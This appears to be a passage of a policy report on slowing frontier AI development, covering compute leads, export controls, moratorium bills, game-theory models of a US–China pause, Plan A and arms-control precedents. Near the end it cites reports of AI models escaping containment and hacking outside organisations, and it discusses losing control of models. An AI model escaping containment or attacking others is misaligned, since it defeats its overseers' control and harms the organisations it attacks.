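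So if American developers halted completely, Chinese developers would probably catch up in seven to 13 months, if their compute kept growing as before. They are about seven months behind now, but they would have to rely more and more on their own research, which the Institute for Progress estimates is about 13 months behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take about a year, even though it puts the present lead at only four to eight months.

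Chinese developers probably won't overcome their shortage of chips by inventing more efficient methods, according to the analysis in ChinaTalk, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and can adopt Chinese inventions too. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project considers DeepSeek's engineering impressive but says that developers at the frontier need both efficient methods and large amounts of compute.

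### Limiting compute and delaying releases

A complete halt is the most extreme option. ChinaTalk examines two milder ones and reaches different conclusions about them.

In the first case, the government limits what American companies can put into AI development, for example by capping their compute or their use of AI to do AI research. According to the analysis, the United States would lose much of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its lead.

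The institute's figures give a rough idea of how much. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if these are worth 13 months, each is worth a little over three. Suppose Chinese compute keeps growing at its usual pace and American companies permanently give up part of theirs:

| Share of compute American developers keep | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months |
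| Half | 8 times | about 10 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6 to 7 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | about 2 months |

The lead would shrink to these values gradually, and copying would reduce it further. Giving up half therefore looks tolerable, but giving up nine tenths would bring the two countries almost level.

The second option is to let companies keep building but make them test each new model for longer before releasing it. Chinese developers would then have only older models to learn from. If following closely saves Chinese developers six months, an extra six-month delay by American companies would roughly cancel that gain. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap would probably stay the same and might even widen. American companies would lose some sales, but not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

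Delaying the release of models avoids the objection that a country restricting itself would be overtaken, because a delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. But companies would still build more capable models and could lose control of them before release, so a delay does little to prevent loss of control. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model. A delay gives the public more time to prepare for each model, but it does not postpone AGI.

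### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September Amodei proposed three steps: independent safety reviewers inside each company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him that development should slow.

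None of these proposals asked a company or a country to stop alone for long. The companies have begun with measures that prepare for a slowdown without causing one, and that put them at little disadvantage. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and many companies share information with METR for its reports on risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made their models harder to copy.

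Supporters also haven't settled what slowing down means. In a ChinaTalk discussion that September, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred to call the goal "pacing" rather than a "pause". If regulators can't measure how fast AI is advancing, they have to limit something else, such as compute.

The AI Futures Project responded to the employees' letter with four options for the United States. The simplest is the temporary halt described earlier, in which all compute goes to customers. The others would allow some development:

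- Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its products would be giving the improvements to its competitors.
- Companies could use AI in their own research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a large effect if AI began to improve itself quickly.
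- Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum.

The compute shares would use up much of the lead. The project assumes that safety research would unintentionally advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. If companies would otherwise use half their compute for capabilities, as in Gan's scenario, the rule amounts to a fivefold cut in compute for capabilities. That would eventually use up seven or eight of the 13 months, by the conversion above. The United States could keep the rule for a while but would have to relax it if China came close.

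The project accepts this, but expects a one-sided slowdown to last about a year at most and would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. In the meantime, China might adopt similar rules for its own safety, and American officials would learn how to enforce such rules. The project also points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. If they race to superhuman AI before they can, China could steal it almost at once, so a slower country with better security might end up further ahead.

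### Freezing American data centres

A more drastic bill before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including sites already under construction. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later introduced a House version. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has densely packed or liquid-cooled computers. Existing centres could keep running, but their owners could not install better chips.

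The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require the government to approve AI products before release and make sure they did not threaten "the future of humanity". But most of the conditions are about other matters, such as jobs, electricity bills, the environment and union labour. Congress could therefore learn how AGI can be built safely and still have to keep the freeze, unless it amended the law.

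The bill's sponsors answer the race objection by proposing to ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. American companies could not escape the freeze by shipping their chips to new data centres abroad, and other governments would have a reason to pass similar laws. China would lose legal access to American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. However, the bill does not mention Chinese companies that rent chips already installed in other countries.

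Under the bill, the American advantage would shrink slowly at first. If American compute stayed constant and Chinese compute doubled each year, a 16-fold advantage would last four years. If Chinese compute grew 3.3-fold each year, the recent rate for the whole world, it would last a little over two. The export ban would make the slower rate more likely, since American companies produce about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. American developers could also take over chips that now do other work. A freeze of a year or two would therefore be unlikely to let China take the lead, but one that lasted until Congress had settled every condition on the list easily could.

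Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, calls such plans "industrial surrender" and argues that each blocked American data centre is one that China does not have to build. He also describes a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and halt all training and modification of systems that used 10²⁵ FLOP or more until a new federal department had issued safety rules. American developers would have to stop work on their strongest models at once, so China's catch-up time of seven to 13 months would start immediately.

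Neither bill is close to becoming law. In March, the Associated Press judged the data-centre bill unlikely to advance, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (PBS, 2026). Its chances improved when the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Overriding a presidential veto would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Republican senator Josh Hawley also wants a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), but supporters would need many more Republicans to override a veto. They would also have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

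US states may act first. New York has paused the largest new data centres for a year, and Texas froze permits in August. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that 45% of planned American capacity is in states whose incoming leaders support starting or extending such pauses. The bank expects the pauses to be short. State pauses don't come with an export ban, so companies can build elsewhere.

### Restricting the rival instead

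A government can also protect its lead by slowing the country behind it. Export controls restrict another country's compute without restricting development at home, and supporters of a slowdown hope they would give the United States more time to be careful. Anthropic claims that stopping distillation and closing the gaps in the controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but the low end of its range is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of what the gap would be without copying.

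The most important gap was that Chinese companies, which could not buy Nvidia's best chips, could rent them in data centres abroad, mainly in Malaysia. In 2025, four engineers flew there from Beijing with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents.

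ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. For every tenth of the rented compute that the remote-access rule actually stops, China's frontier compute falls behind by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The government would have to stop about half of the rented compute to gain the six months in the title.

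That is a delay in compute, and the delay in ability is probably shorter. If Chinese developers lost a third of their compute today, it would set them back about two months by the earlier conversion. Loopholes and weak enforcement could reduce the effect further. The rule exempts systems that recommend content, an exemption officials could interpret broadly, and it doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. Chinese companies have also obtained chips through middlemen. But strict enforcement has worked before. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

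The new rule seems to have had an effect within weeks. Tencent's president said its model training would slow. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Zhipu's next flagship model may slip into 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company loses all its overseas compute. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), a Shanghai investor called the short-term effect of the American measures a "total lockdown".

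Copying is harder to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99%. But resellers in China offer access to Anthropic's Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell the conversations as training data. Developers can also train a model to reconstruct the hidden reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Chinese developers have copied most in programming, where customers have to see the code and the steps the AI takes, so a copier can learn from those and test the results.

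### Do export controls create a stronger rival?

Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build what it can no longer buy. Alibaba is training its next models on its own chips, and The Cipher Brief describes a separate Chinese industry developing outside American influence. If that industry succeeds, the United States will have permanently lost leverage in return for a temporary lead, and will find it much harder to enforce a lockdown later.

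The evidence so far suggests that this will take years. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, CXMT makes a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, and can use only about a fifth of what it makes. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. Analysts cited by Lin expect Huawei to fill part of the gap by 2027 but think the American lead will widen first.

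The controls are also only part of the reason for China's efforts to make its own chips. When the United States offered to sell Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government told its companies to hold off in order to protect its own chip industry. It evidently wants independence whether or not Americans are willing to sell. Controls make that goal more urgent, but they deprive Chinese companies of the equipment they need to reach it. They therefore probably lengthen the American lead for the next few years, but their effect after that is much less certain.

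American policy has not always matched the claim that every month counts. David Sacks, who made that claim, pushed for looser limits on Nvidia's foreign sales while he advised the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pressing for the rule on rented chips while other advisers held it up, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). If a government accepts months of delay for commercial or diplomatic reasons, it can hardly argue that it has no time for safety.

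### How much lead is enough?

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they can slow down safely. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. A government that never decides how large a lead is enough will never use its lead to slow down. Qian argues that fear of China keeps changing how much people think is enough. When tests show a solid American lead, people point to China's electricity, data or engineers instead. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into computing without advanced chips. And of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

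How much risk of losing the race is acceptable depends on how bad losing would be. Suppose the United States would certainly win at full speed, with a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. Taking an extra year would cut that chance to 10% if it still won, but the chance would be 30% if China got to AGI first. Considering only the risk of catastrophe, the extra year is worthwhile if it gives China less than a 50% chance of winning. If a safe Chinese AGI is considered half as bad as a catastrophe, that limit falls to about 18%. If China would be just as careful as the United States, the limit on catastrophe risk alone rises to 100%. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, which is a reason not to assume that China would be less careful.

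A country that stops also has to restart in time to stay ahead. If a new training run took four to six months, as Astra's did, and China needed seven to 13 months to catch up, American companies would have to begin the run within one to nine months of halting. They would have longer if they kept a finished but unreleased model in reserve. The government would also need to know how close China was, which is fairly easy while Chinese companies publish their best models but would be much harder if they stopped doing so.

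A one-sided restriction is most likely to preserve a lead if it is short or mild, companies protect their models from theft and copying, and the rival cannot replace the chips it loses. The lead is in danger if the restriction freezes compute for years or officials can't lift it quickly. It is also in danger if AI begins to automate AI research during the halt, because the follower could then make a year's progress in a few months. Under good conditions, the United States could gain perhaps a year by acting alone. The hardwired pause and MIRI's treaty are both meant to last much longer, so neither could work for long without China.

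## Would rival powers agree to a joint restriction and keep it?

Many opponents consider a lasting agreement between the United States and China hopeless because they think each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Game theorists call this kind of trap a prisoner's dilemma. Whether AI fits that description depends largely on how bad each government thinks losing control of the technology would be.

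### When is racing the best choice?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that pauses may still get there first, but a racing rival is more likely to. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, in which case each state loses C points. A state gets 1 point for a safe win and 0 if its rival wins and stays in control.

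Applied to two equally capable states, their formulas give these average payoffs for one of them:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If C is 1, a state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 0.28, although both could have had 0.50 by pausing. If C is 5, each state does best by matching the other, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. If C is 10, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

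A treaty is therefore much easier to keep when C is 5 than when it is 1, because each government then only needs confidence that the other is really pausing. When C is 1, each would cheat even on a rival it trusted completely, so the treaty also needs inspections and penalties that leave a cheater worse off.

The best choice changes at about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9. In general, a state should join a rival's pause if C is at least W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1. It should pause even while its rival races if C is at least sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1. The letters mean:

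- s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85).
- W is how much more a safe win is worth than a safe loss (1 in the table).
- q is the chance that this state would lose if both made the same choice (0.5 in the table).
- B measures how much racing improves a state's chance of winning (1.5 in the table).

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the loser of a safe race still got 0.3 points, the two thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If one state has a large lead, it may have reason to pause while the follower still has reason to race. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice. It should pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1.4, but the follower should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

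The model shows that racing isn't always in a country's interest, but not which row of the table describes the real world. That depends on the value of C that governments believe in. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Their paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

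An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, lets each team decide how much safety to give up for speed. Danger grows with the number of teams and their hostility to each other. It can also grow when teams know how far their rivals have got, because teams that can see a close race skimp on safety. Treaty inspectors reassure each side that the other is complying, but if they also reveal how advanced each side's models are, both sides will know how close the race is if the treaty collapses. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting on chips and training runs but not on the models' abilities.

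### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed proposal for such a deal. The group published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a scenario intended as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Six people wrote it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause its development in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

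The essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips.
2. They use sales records and other evidence to find the existing ones. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5%.
3. They move all these chips to data centres that both countries may audit.
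4. They raise the ceiling on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount.

China would have reason to sign, since its leaders may share American worries about AI and would benefit from an enforced tie in a race they are losing. Alexander reports that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

Each country would also put nearly all its data centres within the other's reach. American centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and their chips would need regular permission from the rival government to run. If one country broke the deal, the other could withhold permission and destroy the buildings.

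The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would stay hidden and advance fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worth it. A reader of its blog objected that China could gain even from a secret project that failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States in the meantime. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team behind the estimate had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain.

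### How quickly would a country have to catch a cheat?

An agreement deters cheating only if the other side can discover the cheating while there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time that is and how it changes during a pause.

In the calculation, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from a leader, though learning from the leader yields less as the gap closes. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months. Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the ratio of its progress from that learning to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If δ is 13% and u is 3.9, a follower that was six months behind takes about 12 months to catch up.

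The 12 months are an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. He worked backwards from it to find how much of the follower's progress must come from the leader, which is 81% in his full model.

Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader has to discover this and restart its own development before the follower catches up. Its response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

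The window for catching a cheater shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts two years into the pause has 16 times as much compute as one that starts at the beginning, and closes the same gap much faster. A rule that cheating must be detected within a year would be good enough at first. But a country that started cheating in month 12 would need less than nine months to overtake the other, so inspectors who found out after ten months would be too late.

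### What would enough monitoring cost?

Gan gives each country the same invented payoffs. If both comply, each gets 2.5 points before a deduction for inspections. If both race, each gets 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival cheats gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries race.

A country that is caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival restarts and the race resumes. Cheating therefore has no advantage over complying once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since its expected reward is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as for complying. If inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a rate of 0.032 per month is enough to reach 32%.

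Neither country will spend more on inspections than it gains from the agreement, which is 1.5 points. Monitoring costs 27m points in the example, so m can't exceed 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need a window of at least 6.9 months to deter cheating. Once the window is shorter, the agreement costs more than it is worth:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Value of complying, minus monitoring |
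|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, each country would rather have the race, which is worth 1.0. The last date at which both still prefer the agreement is month 18.9. Gan then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
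| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors check it | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | it never starts |

Equal safety research helps because it makes compliance safer and therefore more valuable, while a power that cheats gains nothing from it. After month 31.8, near the end of a planned three-year pause, a power that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

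### How far to trust these dates

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan states that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and on control of AI, and the monitoring cost is also invented. Using the catastrophe risks from his own scenario changes the results substantially. If the risk at full speed is 75%, a race is so deadly that the leader would rather let a cheat go ahead than join in, so its threat to restart is not believable for the first six months. The agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is 25%, the threat is believable, but the agreement is worth less to both sides and lasts only until month 0.1.

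The result is also sensitive to how far behind China is. The estimates in the previous section imply a catch-up time of seven to 13 months. If it is seven months, the window would barely exceed the minimum on the first day.

Deterrence also provides weak protection in this model. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Catching 90% of cheats within the first 12-month window would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Real governments would probably insist on more certainty than the model requires, and might also pay more for it.

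Finally, Gan assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his example, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts, because it develops faster once it restarts. A secret lead would be decisive only if the cheating country could use it before then, perhaps for cyberattacks.

The direction of the effect holds despite all these doubts. As long as compute keeps growing, a pause becomes harder to enforce each month, even if every country complies and the visible gap between them stays the same.

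### Is a joint pause much safer than pausing alone?

Gan's scenario gives these chances of catastrophe, with safety research continuing during each pause:

| | First country to finish ends the danger | Both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
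| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | |

China's participation makes little difference if the pause lasts one year. It matters because it allows a longer pause, since a leader that stops alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. Some one-sided rules are worse than none. If the follower races, a monthly limit on risk in the leading country raises global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the follower's models are also becoming dangerous.

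The low figures depend on the first column's assumption that whoever finishes first can make everyone safe. If the follower instead continues its own less careful project, two years of joint restraint leave a 79% chance of catastrophe. In that case, an agreement would also have to cover how both countries restart.

### What would a halt to chip production change?

In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows. If the two countries also stopped making AI chips, it would stay at 12 months and monitoring that was affordable on the first day would remain so, so an agreement that was feasible at the start would stay feasible. In practice, the catch-up time would still shrink, but more slowly, because better methods also let a secret project move faster.

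Plan A instead lets compute grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous over time. The world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. By that estimate, progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Companies would also have published new methods that the two governments had forbidden anyone to use, and anyone who broke the deal could adopt them immediately.

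The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent cheating, but Forethought doubts that a government would carry it out. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American centres, it would lose its own in return. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and much of their automated industry to stop the cheat from rebuilding. A president or party leader might well prefer to race, and a few days of hesitation could make a strike too late.

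Forethought leans towards halting chips and data centres first and letting methods improve slowly, partly because governments can add chips later, whereas nobody will want to destroy factories worth trillions. The AI Futures Project chose to restrict chips because it thinks large models that reason in plain language are easier to supervise than small, efficient ones that don't. One contributor to the scenario would also prefer to restrict chips, and guesses that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

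A halt to chip production, however, would preserve the American advantage in compute, which gives China less reason to join or comply. In Gan's model, if the leader expects to end up with 60% of the control over AI instead of half, the agreement lasts only until month 2.9, because the follower has less to gain from it. Plan A would attract China by cutting the American share of the world's compute from 80% to 35% and raising China's from 8% to 20%. But if the deal then broke down, China would be much closer to winning than it is today, so the terms most likely to bring China in are also the ones that make a collapse most dangerous for the United States.

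During Plan A's five-year pause, compute would grow only 1.3-fold to twofold a year, compared with fourfold in Gan's example. Other things being equal, that would stretch the 19 months to very roughly three to eight years. But the two countries would enter the pause with similar methods and more equal compute, so each would start with less time to respond. Whether the agreement could last five years would then depend on cheap, fast detection, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

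### What have earlier agreements achieved?

Rivals have kept arms agreements best when each could see what the other was doing. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Their 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles let inspectors watch the two sides destroy nearly 2,700 of them. A year later, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this experiment as technical cooperation that helped arms control.

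The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined when it took effect in 1975 but built a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed tainted meat. Western countries learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

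Satellites can see the large data centres that frontier training runs need, just as they can see missile bases, so a treaty limiting those centres has a fairly good precedent in missile treaties. Research on better methods is harder to detect because a few people can do it in an ordinary office. The closest precedent for banning that research, as MIRI's draft would, is the ban on biological weapons, which is a poor one.

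The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the most common model for an agreement to restrict AI. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check their nuclear materials, and in return they could use nuclear power. The inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 because they normally visited only the sites that Iraq declared. Governments then agreed on stronger rules that give inspectors access to other places, but each country decides whether to accept them. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

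The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of any joint restriction. Every country has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer ones to switch. Anyone could check the result by sampling the air. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But companies had substitutes for these chemicals and could go on selling refrigerators. AGI has no equally profitable substitute, and air sampling can't detect secret training.

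Even successful agreements can end when politics change. Scott Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over Ukraine, and the last of the treaties expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that the United States and China should plan to finish what they need to do within a decade or two.

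Critics also point out that governments signed nuclear treaties after they had seen what the bomb could do. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* argues that an AI pause would have to come before anyone builds a superintelligence, while the danger still sounds like science fiction. This is a serious difference, though smaller accidents may narrow it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cites recent cases in which AI models escaped containment and hacked outside organisations.

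### Did treaties do the work, or did power?

The Washington Free Beacon argues that a treaty won't control AI because the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Four countries beyond the original five have acquired them since 1968.

On this view, alliances and threats did more than the treaty. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but relied on American protection instead. South Korea and Taiwan began weapons programmes and gave them up under American pressure. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. If power mattered more than the treaty, the United States would do better to stay ahead in AI than to bind itself with an agreement.

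But nine nuclear powers are far fewer than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty also made pressure more effective, because it gave governments a rule to enforce and inspectors who could produce evidence. In 1992, for example, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The treaty and the pressure worked together, and nobody can say how many more countries would have built a bomb with only one of them.

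Neither explanation fits China well. The United States can't offer China protection or easily force it to give up AI, so the closest precedent is the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. They signed those because each could destroy the other and neither expected to win the arms race outright. If American leaders believe they can win the AI race, they have less reason to sign a similar agreement. Pressure would work better on third countries, which need chips from a supply chain that the two powers and their partners control.

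### Why inspections can expose secrets

Inspections thorough enough to prove that a rival is complying usually reveal other information too. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that spies had worked undercover in the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq's weapons. An AI inspector might learn how a company trains its models, how its security works or where to aim a missile. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. He leaves this risk out of his own model, which includes only the money spent on monitoring. If governments strongly value their secrets, the agreement would never begin or would end sooner than his model suggests.

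AI Frontiers argues that inspectors working inside the companies would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide, but would also be very well placed to spy. A rule that only limits the size of training runs could instead rely on the methods described earlier, such as signed receipts and slow cables, which reveal much less but are not ready.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, rejects the claim that Plan A requires no trust, arguing that each government would have to trust the monitoring equipment, the officials who settle disputes, and the other's first declaration of its chips. He adds that the AI Futures Project itself rates core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

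Some critics expect China to cheat as a matter of policy. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours arms control for AI because American courts would make American companies obey, while China could break the rules and gain an advantage. The Soviet germ programme supports this argument against a treaty based on promises, but the argument is weaker against a treaty with thorough inspections, which would remove much of that advantage. China also has reason to distrust the United States, which abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

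### Where do the US–China talks stand?

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The United States called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios and the Express Tribune. The governments planned the next exchange for November at the latest.

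The September announcement does not limit chips or training. A joint restriction still did not look close in November, after Trump's speech in Shenzhen against regulation and the new limits on rented chips. As of December 2026, the dialogue is best seen as a place where the two countries could prepare a restriction if they later wanted one.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States and China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that the United States could learn from China about testing and regulation. China already makes companies register and test their models, and the institute finds that this has not dramatically slowed innovation. Either side would give up little by sharing safety tests, though some tests for dangerous abilities could also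 help a rival develop those abilities.

A hotline may be more useful than it seems. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that arms control survived the Cold War less through treaties than through channels of communication. It predicts that a freeze would fail once one side suspected the other of cheating, and it favours rules that help each country whatever its rival does, such as keeping humans in charge of decisions to kill. Those rules would reduce the risk of an accidental war, but they would not delay AGI. In a joint pause, a hotline would mainly help settle false alarms. If inspectors saw unexplained activity at a Chinese data centre, a quick answer could keep the United States from restarting its own development over a mistake.

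### What could other countries do?

A deal between two powers is easier to reach than one among twenty, and at present few other countries could build a frontier model without American or Chinese chips. But both powers need suppliers based in other countries. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. If these three governments refused to supply anyone outside an agreement, a defector would find it much harder to build up its stock of chips. They could hardly impose a restriction on the United States, though, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support.

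Countries without a chip industry could refuse to host data centres for companies escaping the rules. In Plan A they would follow the rules in return for data centres at home, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates. This bargain resembles the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could cause similar resentment, since two countries would make the rules and the others would have little say. It would also spread compute, with the rest of the world holding 45% by 2040. Forethought warns that a third power at the frontier would upset the balance. If Europe caught up, for example, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's data centres.

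Neutral countries could also build the means of inspection before the two powers are ready to use them. In 1976, while the superpowers were still testing nuclear weapons, Sweden persuaded a disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of scientists to work out how to detect underground tests. The group's trials led to the worldwide network that now monitors for nuclear explosions. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect, but the network has detected every test that North Korea has announced.
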